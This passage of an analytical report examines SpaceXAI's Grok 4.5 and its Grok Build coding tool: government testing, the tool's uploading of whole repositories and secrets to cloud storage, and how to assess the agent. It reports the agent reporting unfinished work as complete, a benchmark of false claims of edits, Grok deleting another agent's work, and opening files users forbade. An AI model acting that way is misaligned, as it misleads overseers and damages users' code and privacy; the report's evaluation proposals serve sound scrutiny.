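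The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. The White House official denied that permission had been "required or granted". That may be legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched Anthropic withdraw two models and might not have felt free to refuse.

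While it was still called xAI, SpaceXAI signed a security testing agreement with the government's CAISI, as did Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024. CAISI could therefore have tested Grok 4.5 before its release, but neither version of the model card mentions a government test, and the agreement alone does not show that one took place.

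The government may have thought Grok 4.5 less dangerous. A source told Axios that officials had intervened over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability. Grok was clearly behind Fable 5 and Sol on general benchmarks. It was closer in cybersecurity than its overall rank suggests, scoring 3.4 points below Mythos 5 on CyberGym. But it scored only 2.3 points above Opus 4.8, which the June ban had not covered. CyberGym also tests models on known vulnerabilities, so it gives little idea of how well they find new ones.

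Officials may have left Grok alone because of its ability, after a private test, or out of favouritism, and the public evidence does not show which. Dellinger was right to notice the difference in treatment, but customers can learn almost nothing from it about whether Grok was safe to use.

### The Grok Build uploads

On 12 July, four days after the launch, a researcher known as Cerblab showed that Grok Build was copying programmers' entire projects to SpaceXAI's cloud storage. Cerblab found this by examining the data the tool sent over the network. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes the findings in detail.

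Grok Build sent the files it had read while working, unredacted, including one that held passwords and other secrets. It also packaged the whole repository, with every tracked file and the history of past changes, and uploaded it separately, regardless of which files the agent needed. That history could still contain a password that a programmer had deleted years earlier.

One test task required 192 kilobytes of data, but Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) put the ratio at about 26,000 to one, and The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* put it at 27,800. The figures probably differ because the first counts a gigabyte as 1,000 megabytes and the second as 1,024. The Next Web also reported that the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code, and that the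 uploads included files the user had told it not to open.

The uploads appeared to stop soon after Cerblab published, without users installing an update, which suggests SpaceXAI changed something on its own servers. On 13 July Musk promised the company would delete all user data uploaded up to then. SpaceXAI said it never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

By 15 July it had also released Grok Build's code under an open-source licence, presumably to regain trust (Willison, 2026). The company said it had kept other users' data by default during the early beta, respected the choice of anyone who turned uploading off, and ended the default on 12 July. That is consistent with The Next Web's point about forbidden files, because telling an agent to leave a file alone is different from changing a privacy setting.

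SpaceXAI responded quickly and did more than apologize. Anyone can now inspect the open-source program and see what it sends, but outsiders cannot use it to check that SpaceXAI deleted the data it already had. Axios noted that nobody outside the company knew how many people were affected, how long the data had been stored or whether anyone had looked at it. Programmers whose projects contained passwords or access keys might still need to replace them.

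Rivals' data practices had also drawn criticism. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping user data from those models for 30 days for safety work, even though some business customers had zero-retention agreements. However, Axios reported that Grok Build's users may not have realised the material was leaving their computers.

Osmani's rule of using Grok for lower-stakes work also doesn't fully cover the risk from the uploads, because a programmer could ask for a trivial change and still send a company's whole codebase to SpaceXAI. To judge that risk, a customer needed to consider what else was in the repository.

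### How much the record matters for a coding model

There is a fairly strong case for ignoring the earlier scandals when judging only how Grok 4.5 would behave in a programmer's editor. It was primarily a text model, and it was not yet in the consumer apps or on X, where the abuses had occurred. If xAI was right that bad instructions caused the Hitler posts, a new model with different instructions would not necessarily repeat them. But SpaceXAI planned to add Grok 4.5 to its apps and X later, where the old record would be much more relevant.

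The scandals are better evidence about SpaceXAI's habits. In 2025, in January 2026 and again with Grok Build, the company released something with weak limits or a risky default and corrected it after outsiders objected. Business customers depend on those habits whichever model they buy, because SpaceXAI can change its service without customers installing anything. Three cases are too few to show that SpaceXAI protected code worse than its rivals did, but they are a good reason to ask for proof that it protects customers' code.

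The coding model also needs its own tests. SpaceXAI's internal FalseClaimBench checks whether an agent reports edits or fixes it never made. Grok's reports were fully true 84 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for Opus 4.8. The measure is useful, but SpaceXAI designed the test, ran it and published the result. Kodus later found that Grok had reported a job as complete before it was finished.

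TMTPost's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了* ("Grok 4.5 and Claude 4.8 'came to blows' on my computer") describes a different failure, in which Grok deleted work that Claude had done and then apologised, during a trial by the Chinese publication AIX Caijing. Although this is a single incident, it is a more relevant warning than the Hitler posts for someone who leaves an agent alone with a project.

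An outside tester could measure the risk by giving Grok and its rivals the same projects and permissions, then counting how often each deletes files without permission, reports work it has not done or obeys malicious instructions hidden in the code. Others could repeat SpaceXAI's refusal tests with their own prompts. An auditor with access to SpaceXAI's storage could check whether the company had deleted the uploaded repositories. Good results would address most of the practical objections, but not those of the users who told Osmani's community they would avoid Grok because of its owner.
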